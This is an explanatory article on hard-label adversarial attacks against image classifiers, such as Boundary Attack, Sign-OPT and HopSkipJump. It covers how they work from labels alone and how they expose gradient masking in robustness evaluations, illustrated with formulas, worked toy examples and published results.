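# Hard-label adversarial attacks and their use in testing for gradient obfuscation

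## What is a hard-label attack, and why can gradients mislead a robustness test?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For example, changes to a photograph's pixel values that are too small for a person to notice can change a neural network's label for it from "cat" to "truck". An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such inputs. A hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, searches using only the label the model returns for each input it tries.

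Many commercial services return only a label, which makes hard-label attacks a practical security concern. Researchers also use these attacks to check the results of other attacks. Most robustness tests rely on the model's gradients, the derivatives that show how its output responds to a small change in each input value. Some models have gradients that are zero, noisy or wrong. Gradient-based attacks fail on these models, making the models look robust. A hard-label attack doesn't use gradients, so it may still find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed.

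### Adversarial examples within a limit

An image classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the largest. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition formally. Let x be an image of true class y that the classifier gets right, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g_k be the logit for class k. An input z is an adversarial example for x when

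$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The l-infinity norm in the middle condition is the largest change to any single input value, and the perturbation limit ε is the maximum allowed. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a box centred on x, called the l-infinity ball. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice of ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each of an image's 3,072 values may then change by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels, and all of them may change at once.

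Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack limited to ε. The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. One network in Croce and Hein's tests classified 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% after AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, so the success rate was about 49%.

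Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Finding the true value would require knowing, for every test image, whether an adversarial example exists anywhere in the box, and an attack checks only some of the points in it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail when one exists, so the measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

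### Three levels of access

A white-box attack has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A score-based attack uses the class scores or probabilities that the model returns but cannot compute gradients directly. A hard-label attack uses only the top label. This division goes back to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which also distinguished transfer attacks, where the gradients of a substitute model are used to create examples that may also fool the target. The hard-label setting has changed little since. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes an attacker who can query a model, for example through an online interface, but receives only the top label for each query and does not know the architecture.

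An attacker who has the model's weights can compute its scores, and the scores determine the label, so a white-box attacker can always run a hard-label attack too. A white-box attack should therefore never be weaker than a hard-label attack. If a hard-label attack finds adversarial examples where a white-box attack finds none, under the same perturbation limit, then the white-box attack was a poor test of that model.

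### What PGD maximises

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It starts at the image, or at a random point in the box around it, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

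Here L is a loss, θ is the model's weights and α is the step size. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The operator Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from its original value, and implementations also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Taking signs suits the l-infinity limit, which applies to each value separately and so lets all of them move at once. It also makes the size of the gradient irrelevant, unless the computer records it as exactly zero.

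An attacker wants to change the predicted label, but the label has no useful derivative because it is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction changes. PGD therefore maximises a surrogate loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Increasing this loss usually helps to change the label, but not always. Suppose that at one point a three-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. The prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. At another point, the true class gets 0.45 and one other class gets 0.55, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Maximising the loss therefore selects the first point, although the attack succeeds only at the second.

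Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust PGD on the networks they studied. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from each of two datasets, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do significantly better. The conjecture covers only gradient-based attacks on models whose gradients are informative, so it doesn't justify trusting PGD when the gradients are misleading.

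### Gradient masking and gradient obfuscation

Papernot and colleagues (2016) named the problem "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input the label of the most similar training example. More generally, gradient masking occurs whenever a model's gradients do not help to find adversarial examples that exist. Such defences are weak because the model remains sensitive in the same directions, and an attacker can discover those directions by other means.

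They attacked the target through a substitute network, which they trained on labels obtained by querying the target. In one test, the target had been trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.15. Attacks computed from its own gradients, with a limit of 0.4, fooled it 43.29% of the time, while attacks computed from the undefended substitute fooled it 71.25% of the time. When the target had instead been trained against perturbations of 0.3, its own gradients gave the stronger attack, with a success rate of 29.56% compared with 10.30% for the substitute. Training against larger perturbations seems to have moved the decision boundary, whereas the weaker training had partly just flattened the gradients near the data.

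In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used "gradient obfuscation" in a narrower sense, for masking that results from how someone built the defence, whether or not they intended it. The term excludes misleading gradients that a network happens to learn during training. They found that gradient obfuscation arises in three ways.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step without a derivative or the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the string unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under an attack its inventors had designed for it. Athalye and colleagues ran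 the real encoding forwards but substituted a smooth ramp when computing derivatives, and accuracy fell to 0%. Quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to save memory, have the same weakness. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere and that the resulting resistance to simple gradient attacks is illusory.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network each time it runs. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. In the defence's original evaluation, the strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8% on images that the model had originally classified correctly. An attack that optimised over the whole distribution of resizings and paddings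 reduced this to 0.0%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defences that run an optimisation loop or a generative model before classifying. When the loop is unrolled into a single computation, it behaves like a very deep network, and derivatives passed back through it shrink towards zero or grow without bound. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by approximating the derivative of the cleaning step instead of computing it. Defences of this kind are still hard to test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of recent literature, lists incorrect gradients in purification by diffusion models among its examples of masking, and concludes that no single procedure yet covers every setting.

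The examples come from a case study of defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, with a success rate of 45%. The other two were forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, and their claims stood. Nine papers from one conference cannot establish how common the problem is, and one of the seven methods was proposed as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a defence. Still, most of these methods had been tested against iterative attacks of the kind then considered adequate, and those tests had greatly overestimated their robustness.

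The successful attacks in the case study were all white-box attacks, not hard-label ones. Researchers had adapted them by hand after working out what was wrong with each defence's gradients. This diagnosis takes skill and time, and a tester who does not suspect a problem will not begin it. A hard-label attack needs no diagnosis, as a small example shows.

### Multiplying the logits by 1,000

Take a toy classifier with two input values and three classes, A, B and C. The input has both values at 0.5, its true class is A, and the perturbation limit is 0.1. Write u and v for the changes to the two values. The logits are

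$$z_A = 5 - 15u, \qquad z_B = 3 + 10v, \qquad z_C = 1 .$$

At the original input, A's score is 2 higher than B's. Raising both u and v by t shrinks this gap to 2 − 25t, which reaches zero at t = 0.08, so adversarial examples exist within the limit. PGD finds one in four steps. The gradient of the cross-entropy is positive in both coordinates, so each step of size 0.025 raises both, and the fourth reaches u = v = 0.1, where B scores 4.0 and A scores 3.5.

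Now suppose that a "defence" multiplies every logit by 1,000. The cross-entropy gradient, in the form given by Croce and Hein, is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where the probabilities p_i come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. The lead of A over B is now 2,000, and the probability of B is about e^(−2000), or roughly 10^(−869). The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^(−45). The computer stores a zero, rounds the probability of A to exactly 1, and every term of the gradient disappears.

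| | Original classifier | Logits × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at the input (A, B, C) | 5, 3, 1 | 5000, 3000, 1000 |
| Probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.143 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the two values | (2.00, 1.17) | (0, 0) |
| First PGD step | (+0.025, +0.025) | (0, 0) |
| Label at the input | A | A |
| Label at u = v = 0.1 | B | B |
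| Distance to the boundary along (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

PGD started from the input never moves, so the tester records the input as robust. Random starting points do not help, because the gradient vanishes wherever A's original lead over B exceeds about 0.1, which in this example is about 97% of the box. The problem would not arise in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs, and the tiny gradient would have the right ones.

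Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the two classifiers still return the same label for every query. A hard-label attack run with the same random seed would therefore make the same queries to both and end with the same perturbation. The last row of the table gives the boundary distance g(d), which is how far one must move from the input in direction d before the label changes. Many hard-label attacks work with this quantity. Rescaling the logits does not change it, and neither does applying any other strictly increasing function, as long as the same function is applied to every logit.

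A score-based attack, which uses the model's output probabilities, would do no better than PGD here. It estimates slopes by comparing scores at nearby inputs, and over most of the box those scores would all be 1, 0, 0. Brendel and colleagues made the general point that in defended networks, a sharp-edged plateau around each training input hides both the gradient and numerical estimates of it.

Real networks show the same failure. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Six variants of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, each with 100 steps and five restarts, all gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%, which would have been an extraordinary result. With a loss based on the difference between logits, the same six variants gave between 40.21% and 42.30%. Dividing the logits by a constant was also enough to bring the cross-entropy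 attack much closer to the truth. (The designers of the defence had not been misled. They had reported 43.17%.)

An older case is defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T and then removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that with T = 100 the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the gradient became so small that it rounded to zero as a 32-bit number. In a companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to an existing attack. The modified attack made the network misclassify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a class the attacker chose, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. The simplest one-step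 gradient attack still failed after the same correction, so underflow was not the only obstacle, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain this failure.

Gradients can also be wrong without being zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how rounding distorts the cross-entropy gradient as the gap between the two largest logits changes, and proposes rescaling the logits at each step according to that gap. In the toy example, this would give both classifiers the same gradient, and PGD would succeed on both. White-box testers can therefore fix the scaling problem easily if they know to apply this method, but thermometer encoding and random resizing each need a different fix.

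### What labels leave out

The insensitivity to scale comes from discarding information, which makes the attack harder. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng et al., 2018) shows that an ordinary attack loss, when computed from the label alone, changes from a smooth surface into flat regions separated by cliffs. On a flat region, the attacker has no slope to follow.

In the toy example, every point within 0.08 of the input gets the label A, so an attacker could query thousands of points there without learning whether to raise or lower the two values. A single gradient of the original classifier would have shown which way to change both values, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving away from the input in a random direction until the label changes eventually produces a misclassified input, but Brendel and colleagues note that the resulting perturbations are orders of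 magnitude larger than those of better attacks.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that hard-label attacks have to confine their search to a narrow region around the decision boundary because labels become informative there. For example, at the boundary point u = v = 0.08, raising u by 0.01 and lowering v by 0.01 produces the label B, while the opposite move produces A, which shows that the first input value matters more than the second. Repeating this comparison for each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would take thousands of queries, and the result would hold only near that boundary point.

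## How can an attack follow a decision boundary using only labels?

PGD starts at or near the image and moves outwards until the label changes. Most hard-label attacks instead start at a distant point that the model already misclassifies and move towards the image while keeping the label wrong. An attacker who stops such an attack early still has a misclassified input, though its perturbation may be too large for the attack to count as a success.

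The attacks below differ in how they use the labels they collect near the boundary. Boundary Attack uses each label to accept or reject a single random move. OPT and its successors use labels to measure or compare distances along different directions, while HopSkipJump averages many labels to estimate the boundary's orientation. These attacks mostly measure perturbations by l2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which matters when the limit is on the largest change instead. Below, x is the original image with true class y, n is its number of input values, and f(z) is the label the model returns for an input z.

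### A random walk that stays on the wrong side

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts by drawing every pixel value at random from the full range, and redraws until the model misclassifies the resulting image. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, it starts with any image that the model gives that label.

Let D be the l2 distance between the current adversarial point and the original image. At each step, the attack draws a random Gaussian vector, scales it to a small fraction of D, and adds it to the current point. It projects the result back onto the sphere of radius D around the original image, so the point moves sideways without changing its distance from the image. It then moves the point straight towards the image by another small fraction of D. If the model still misclassifies the new point, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it returns to the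 previous point and draws again.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it proceeds. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should end on the misclassified side. A much lower share suggests that the boundary curves too much at that scale, so the attack shortens the sideways move. It lengthens the move if the share is 50% or more. Similarly, it shortens the inward move when too few attempts succeed and lengthens it when too many do. Near the image, the boundary usually looks flatter and only very small inward moves succeed. The attack has converged when the length of the inward move is close to zero.

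This procedure needs no model of the boundary and hardly any tuning, but it is slow. If every inward move covers 1% of the remaining distance, the attack needs 69 successful moves to halve the perturbation, and more as the moves shrink. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues found that the attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image before converging. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack took 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations. DeepFool, a simpler white-box attack, took 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations.

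The resulting perturbations were about as small as those of the white-box attacks, partly because of how those attacks were configured. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* points out that Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with one fixed value of a parameter that users normally tune for each image. With tuning, the white-box attack reached an average l2 distance of 1.94 on ImageNet, while Boundary Attack was still at 3.77 after about 261,000 queries.

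### Measuring the distance along a ray

OPT, the attack that *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* proposes, replaces the walk with an ordinary minimisation problem. Along a ray leaving the image in direction d, the boundary distance is

$$g(d)=\min\left\{\lambda>0 : f\!\left(x+\lambda\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}\right)\neq y\right\},$$

and the attack looks for the direction that makes g(d) as small as possible. The label jumps at the boundary, but g usually does not: tilting the ray slightly usually changes the distance slightly. This holds even for models whose outputs are themselves step functions. The same paper used OPT against gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradients at all, and found small perturbations with about 30,000 queries per input.

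Because only labels are available, the attack has to find g(d) by trial. For a new direction, it tests points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes. The boundary then lies between the last two points, and a binary search locates it more precisely by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. The coarse search is needed first because a ray can cross the boundary several times, and a binary search over the whole ray might settle on a distant crossing. Once the attack knows g(d), it can start the search along a slightly tilted ray from the old value, moving out or in by 1% at a time until the boundary is again between two points.

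To improve the direction, OPT estimates the slope of g by finite differences. It draws a random Gaussian vector r, measures g again in the tilted direction d + βr with β = 0.005, and computes

$$\frac{g(d+\beta r)-g(d)}{\beta}\;r .$$

This vector points along r if the tilt lengthened the distance, and against r otherwise. Averaging the results for 20 random vectors gives a rough gradient. The attack then moves d a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, choosing the step size by trying several.

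On a small CIFAR-10 network, OPT reached an average l2 distance of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed about 220,000 to reach 0.150. Boundary Attack did better in targeted attacks on the same network, reaching 0.221 after about 141,000 queries, while OPT was still at 0.230 after about 187,000. All these counts are high, and OPT spends most of its queries on binary searches. The two distances in the formula differ by very little, so the attack has to measure each very precisely to get a reliable difference.

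### One label in place of a binary search

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, removed most of these searches. They observed that an attacker can find out whether a tilt lengthens or shortens the distance without measuring the new distance. It is enough to go out along the tilted ray exactly as far as the old boundary distance and check the label there:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(g(d+\beta r)-g(d)\bigr)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } f\!\left(x+g(d)\,\dfrac{d+\beta r}{\|d+\beta r\|}\right)=y,\\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

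If the label is still correct, the boundary must be further away along the new ray; otherwise, the ray has already crossed it.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how this saves queries. It returns B instead of A once 15u + 10v exceeds 2, where u and v are the changes to its two input values. Along the direction (1, 0), the boundary is at distance 0.133. To test the tilted direction (1, 0.1), the attacker queries the point at distance 0.133 along it, which is (0.1327, 0.0133). There 15u + 10v is about 2.12, so the classifier returns B, which means the boundary is closer in the tilted direction. Finding the new distance, 0.126, would have taken a series of further queries.

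Sign-OPT repeats this test for 200 random vectors, multiplies each vector by its sign, adds up the results, and moves d in the opposite direction to the sum. It then runs one binary search to measure the distance in the new direction. The sum is a useful estimate of the gradient of g even though each sign is crude. Each random vector has one component along the gradient and many at right angles to it. Multiplying by the sign makes the component along the gradient positive every time, so it accumulates. The other components are as likely to be positive as negative, so they tend to cancel.

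Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated how accurate the sum is. For q random directions at right angles to one another, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\sqrt{q}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi n}} ,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 a useless one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 and q = 200, the formula gives 0.20. Exact distances along the same 200 directions would give about √(q/n), or 0.26, so the signs keep roughly 80% of the accuracy. Suppose that an exact distance costs 12 queries. The attacker would then pay 2,400 queries for a cosine of 0.26, whereas 2,400 sign tests would give 0.71.

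Sign-OPT needed far fewer queries than OPT or Boundary Attack to find close adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 queries, the average l2 distance was 0.26 for Sign-OPT, 0.77 for OPT and 3.12 for Boundary Attack. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT's average distance after 30,000 queries was 2.99, smaller than either of the others reached after 160,000. Cheng and colleagues also tried combining the signs by solving for the smallest vector that agrees with all 200 of them. This performed about the same as summing them, so the simple sum seems to lose little of the information in the labels.

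The Sign-OPT paper also reported that its attack beat Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on CIFAR-10, with an average distance of 0.13 after 12,000 queries, compared with 0.25 for the white-box attack. This should not happen if the white-box attack is working well. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* had measured 0.10 for the same white-box attack on the same network design, after tuning it for each image. Sign-OPT's apparent advantage probably came from weak settings of the white-box attack.

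### Directions from other models, and momentum

The cosine formula implies that Sign-OPT's estimates become less accurate on larger pictures if the number of sign tests stays the same. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so 200 sign tests give an expected cosine of only 0.03. The attacker can use more queries, find better directions than random ones, or make better use of poor estimates.

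Prior-OPT, from the same paper by Ma and colleagues, gets better search directions from surrogate models, the substitute networks used in transfer attacks. At each step, the attack finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary, which requires no queries to the target. It then computes the gradient of the surrogate's logit gap at that point. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's own boundary distance, so it shows how the attacker should tilt the ray if the target were the surrogate.

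The attacker does not know in advance how far to trust this direction. One simple option is to add it to the random vectors and test its sign like theirs. Ma and colleagues tried this as Prior-Sign-OPT, and their analysis shows a curious weakness. A surrogate direction that matched the true gradient perfectly would receive the same weight as each of the 199 random vectors beside it, and the cosine of the combined estimate would be only 0.07. Prior-OPT therefore treats the two kinds of direction differently. It first makes the surrogate directions p₁, …, p_s and the random vectors perpendicular to one another. It combines the random ones into a single unit vector w using one sign test each, and then measures the slope of g along w and along each surrogate direction by binary search:

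$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{g(d+\beta p_i)-g(d)}{\beta}\,p_i\;+\;\frac{g(d+\beta w)-g(d)}{\beta}\,w .$$

The attack gives a large weight to a good surrogate direction, which has a steep slope, while a useless direction has little effect on the estimate because its slope is near zero. The attack needs to measure only s + 1 extra distances per step. For a CIFAR-10 image and q = 200, a surrogate direction whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.3 would raise the expected cosine of the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.36.

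This saves more queries when the surrogate closely resembles the target. Ma and colleagues averaged l2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Against ResNet-101, with the smaller ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT reached 2.84 after 5,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was still at 4.75 after 10,000. The same surrogate hardly helped against Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture: after 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT was at 9.63 and Sign-OPT at 9.90. With four more surrogates, all transformers or close relatives, Prior-OPT reached 12.1 after 2,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was still slightly above that after 8,000. Against another transformer, ViT, Prior-OPT with the ResNet-50 surrogate did slightly worse than plain Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries.

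The surrogate also reintroduces gradients into an attack that is attractive because it needs none. These gradients come from a different model, so masking in the target does not affect them. But if the tester trained the surrogate with the same defence, its gradients could be masked in the same way.

ARS-OPT makes better use of poor estimates by adding momentum. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, adapts a classical method by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. The attack keeps the current direction d_t and a second vector m_t, which accumulates past updates. It estimates the gradient at a lookahead direction between the two, and then updates both:

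$$\tilde d_t=(1-a_t)\,d_t+a_t\,m_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=\tilde d_t-\frac{1}{\hat L}\,G_1,\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t-\frac{\zeta_t}{a_t}\,G_2 .$$

The number a_t, between 0 and 1, sets how far to look ahead, L̂ is an upper estimate of how quickly the slope of g can change, and ζ_t is a step size that follows from n, q and L̂. The attack obtains G₁ by combining random vectors by their signs, as in Sign-OPT, and measuring the slope of g along the result. G₁ captures only the small part of the gradient that lies along this one direction, so on average it is too short. G₂ is G₁ multiplied by a factor that corrects the average. This factor is about 24 for a CIFAR-10 image with q = 200. The correction also magnifies the noise, but m_t changes slowly and averages the noise over many steps.

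In theory the gain is substantial. After T steps, the remaining excess distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² for an idealised version of the algorithm, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, meaning that it has a single valley, and nothing guarantees this for a neural network. The measured gains were less even:

| Mean l2 distance on ImageNet | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | ARS-OPT |
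|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, any wrong label, 10,000 queries | 8.79 | 4.03 | 9.30 |
| Inception-v4, chosen wrong label, 20,000 queries | 16.28 | 19.80 | 12.69 |
| Swin Transformer, any wrong label, 10,000 queries | 9.90 | 9.62 | 7.21 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, where the attack starts from another photograph and has a greater distance to cover. In a targeted attack on Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT reached a distance of 19.7 after 6,000 queries, while Sign-OPT took 20,000 to reach about the same distance. In the untargeted attack on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Prior-OPT, by contrast, had a large gain in the untargeted attack on that network and a loss in the long targeted one.

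In the paper's experiments, a simpler change often helped more than momentum. When ARS-OPT drew its random vectors from a space of 56 by 56 pixels instead of the full picture, its distance on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92. The formula for the cosine suggests that the improvement came from cutting n from 268,203 to 9,408. The restriction helps only if enough of the true gradient lies in the smaller space, as it evidently did here.

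### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) returned to moving along the boundary in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. They noted that Boundary Attack wastes queries by discarding every rejected move, even though rejected moves also carry information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump collects a batch of labels around one boundary point, uses all of them to estimate a direction, and takes one long step. The attack repeats three operations.

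The attack starts from a misclassified point and first finds the boundary by binary search between that point and the original image. The search stops at a point x_t just on the misclassified side.

Next, it estimates the direction in which the model's mistake becomes more decisive. Let S be the gap between the highest logit of any wrong class and the logit of the true class, so that S is positive where the model is wrong, negative where it is right and zero on the boundary. The attacker cannot see S, only its sign φ, which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. HopSkipJump draws B random vectors r₁, …, r_B of length 1, queries the points a small distance δ away from x_t along each, and computes

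$$\hat G=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\phi(x_t+\delta r_b)-\bar\phi\bigr)\,r_b ,$$

where φ̄, called the baseline, is the average of the B signs. Without the baseline, this is essentially the same sum of signed random vectors as in Sign-OPT. The difference is where the attacker looks. Sign-OPT tests points at a fixed distance from the original image, whereas HopSkipJump tests points in every direction around x_t.

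The binary search leaves x_t slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so more than half of the nearby points may have wrong labels. The baseline corrects for this imbalance. If 90 of 100 signs are +1, the plain sum is mostly noise, because most of the random vectors are added with the same sign. Subtracting the average sign, 0.8, gives the 10 rare labels a weight of 1.8 each and the 90 common ones a weight of 0.2.

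Finally, HopSkipJump sets the step size. It starts with the current point's distance from the original image divided by √t, where t is the step number, and halves the step size until the new point gets a wrong label. The next binary search then moves that point back to the boundary, ideally closer to the image than before.

Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the bias of the direction estimate at a point exactly on the boundary:

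$$\cos\angle\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat G],\,\nabla S(x_t)\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\frac{9\,L^2\,\delta^2\,n^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2^2} .$$

Here L limits how quickly the gradient of S can change. The average estimate points almost exactly along the true gradient when the test points are close enough to x_t. The bound becomes weaker if the boundary curves sharply, the test points are far from x_t or the input has many values, and stronger if S is steep. Since δ and n appear only as a product, the attack sets δ to the previous point's distance from the image divided by n. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies L and the length of ∇S by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

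The bound applies to the average over all possible random vectors, and any single estimate is much noisier. The first batch has 100 vectors, and by the formula for Sign-OPT its expected cosine on a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.14. Later batches grow in proportion to √t, which reduces the noise as the attack progresses. Binary searches need fewer queries, about 24 each for a CIFAR-10 image under the l-infinity norm. Five steps therefore take roughly 1,000 queries.

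A second theorem shows that if the attacker knew the exact gradients, the l2 version of HopSkipJump would converge to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, as it must be at the nearest boundary point. That point might be the nearest only in its neighbourhood. The proof does not cover the l-infinity version, and it requires step sizes that shrink faster than the 1/√t the algorithm uses. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with the l2 distance, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT used similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended at a smaller distance.

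The l-infinity version changes two operations. It replaces the estimated gradient by its signs, as PGD does:

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=x_t+\xi_t\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat G).$$

It also returns to the boundary differently. The l2 version slides the point along a straight line towards the image, shrinking all the changes in proportion. The l-infinity version clips each value i separately to within c of its original value:

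$$\bigl[\Pi_c(z)\bigr]_i=\min\bigl\{\max\{z_i,\;x_i-c\},\;x_i+c\bigr\}.$$

The binary search looks for the smallest c at which the clipped point still has a wrong label. Clipping reduces only the changes larger than c.

### One iteration by hand

On the earlier toy classifier, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the l-infinity version can start at the change (u, v) = (0.30, −0.10). The classifier labels this point B, which is wrong, but the change of 0.30 in u is three times the limit.

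The first binary search varies c between 0 and 0.30. At c = 0.15, the clipped change is (0.15, −0.10), so 15u + 10v = 1.25 and the label is A. At c = 0.225, the label is B. The search converges to c = 0.20, where the change is (0.20, −0.10).

The test distance δ is 0.30 divided by the two input values, or 0.15. Suppose that the attack draws only four random vectors:

- (0.80, −0.60), where the label is B, so φ = +1
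- (0.96, −0.28), where the label is B, so φ = +1
- (0.00, 1.00), where the label is B, so φ = +1
- (−0.60, −0.80), where the label is A, so φ = −1

The baseline is the average of the four signs, 0.5, so the first three vectors get a weight of 0.5 and the last gets −1.5. Their weighted sum is (1.78, 1.26), and dividing by B − 1 = 3 gives an estimate of about (0.59, 0.42). This is less than 2 degrees from the direction of the true gradient of S, (15, 10), whereas the plain sum without the baseline, (2.36, 0.92), is about 12 degrees off.

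Both entries of the estimate are positive, so the step raises both values. The initial step size is the current distance, 0.20, divided by √1. The new change is (0.40, 0.10), where the label is B, so the step doesn't need to be halved. The last binary search then reduces c until the label is about to change.

| Operation | Change (u, v) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (0.30, −0.10) | 0.30 |
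| Clip to the boundary | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.20 |
| Signed step of 0.20 | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.40 |
| Clip to the boundary | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.08 |

The signed step doubled the largest change, but it also made v help the attack instead of working against it. Clipping could then reduce u much further, to 0.08, which is the smallest possible l-infinity perturbation for this classifier and is within the limit of 0.1. Multiplying the logits by 1,000, which stopped PGD completely, would not change any number in the table.

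Attacking a real image takes more than one step. With a cosine of 0.14 between the estimate and the gradient, and roughly Gaussian gradient entries, only about 55% of the estimate's signs would be correct. Across 3,072 input values, even this small majority moves the point in a useful direction, and later steps can correct some of the wrong signs.

### Why l2 attacks do badly under an l-infinity limit

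An attack that minimises the l2 distance converges to a different point. On the toy classifier, it reaches the boundary with the change (0.092, 0.062), which alters the more influential value more. The l2 length of this change is 0.111, slightly less than the 0.113 of (0.08, 0.08), but its largest change to a single value is 0.092 instead of 0.08. If each value may change by at most 0.085, even a perfect l2 attack would make this input appear robust, although an adversarial example exists within the limit.

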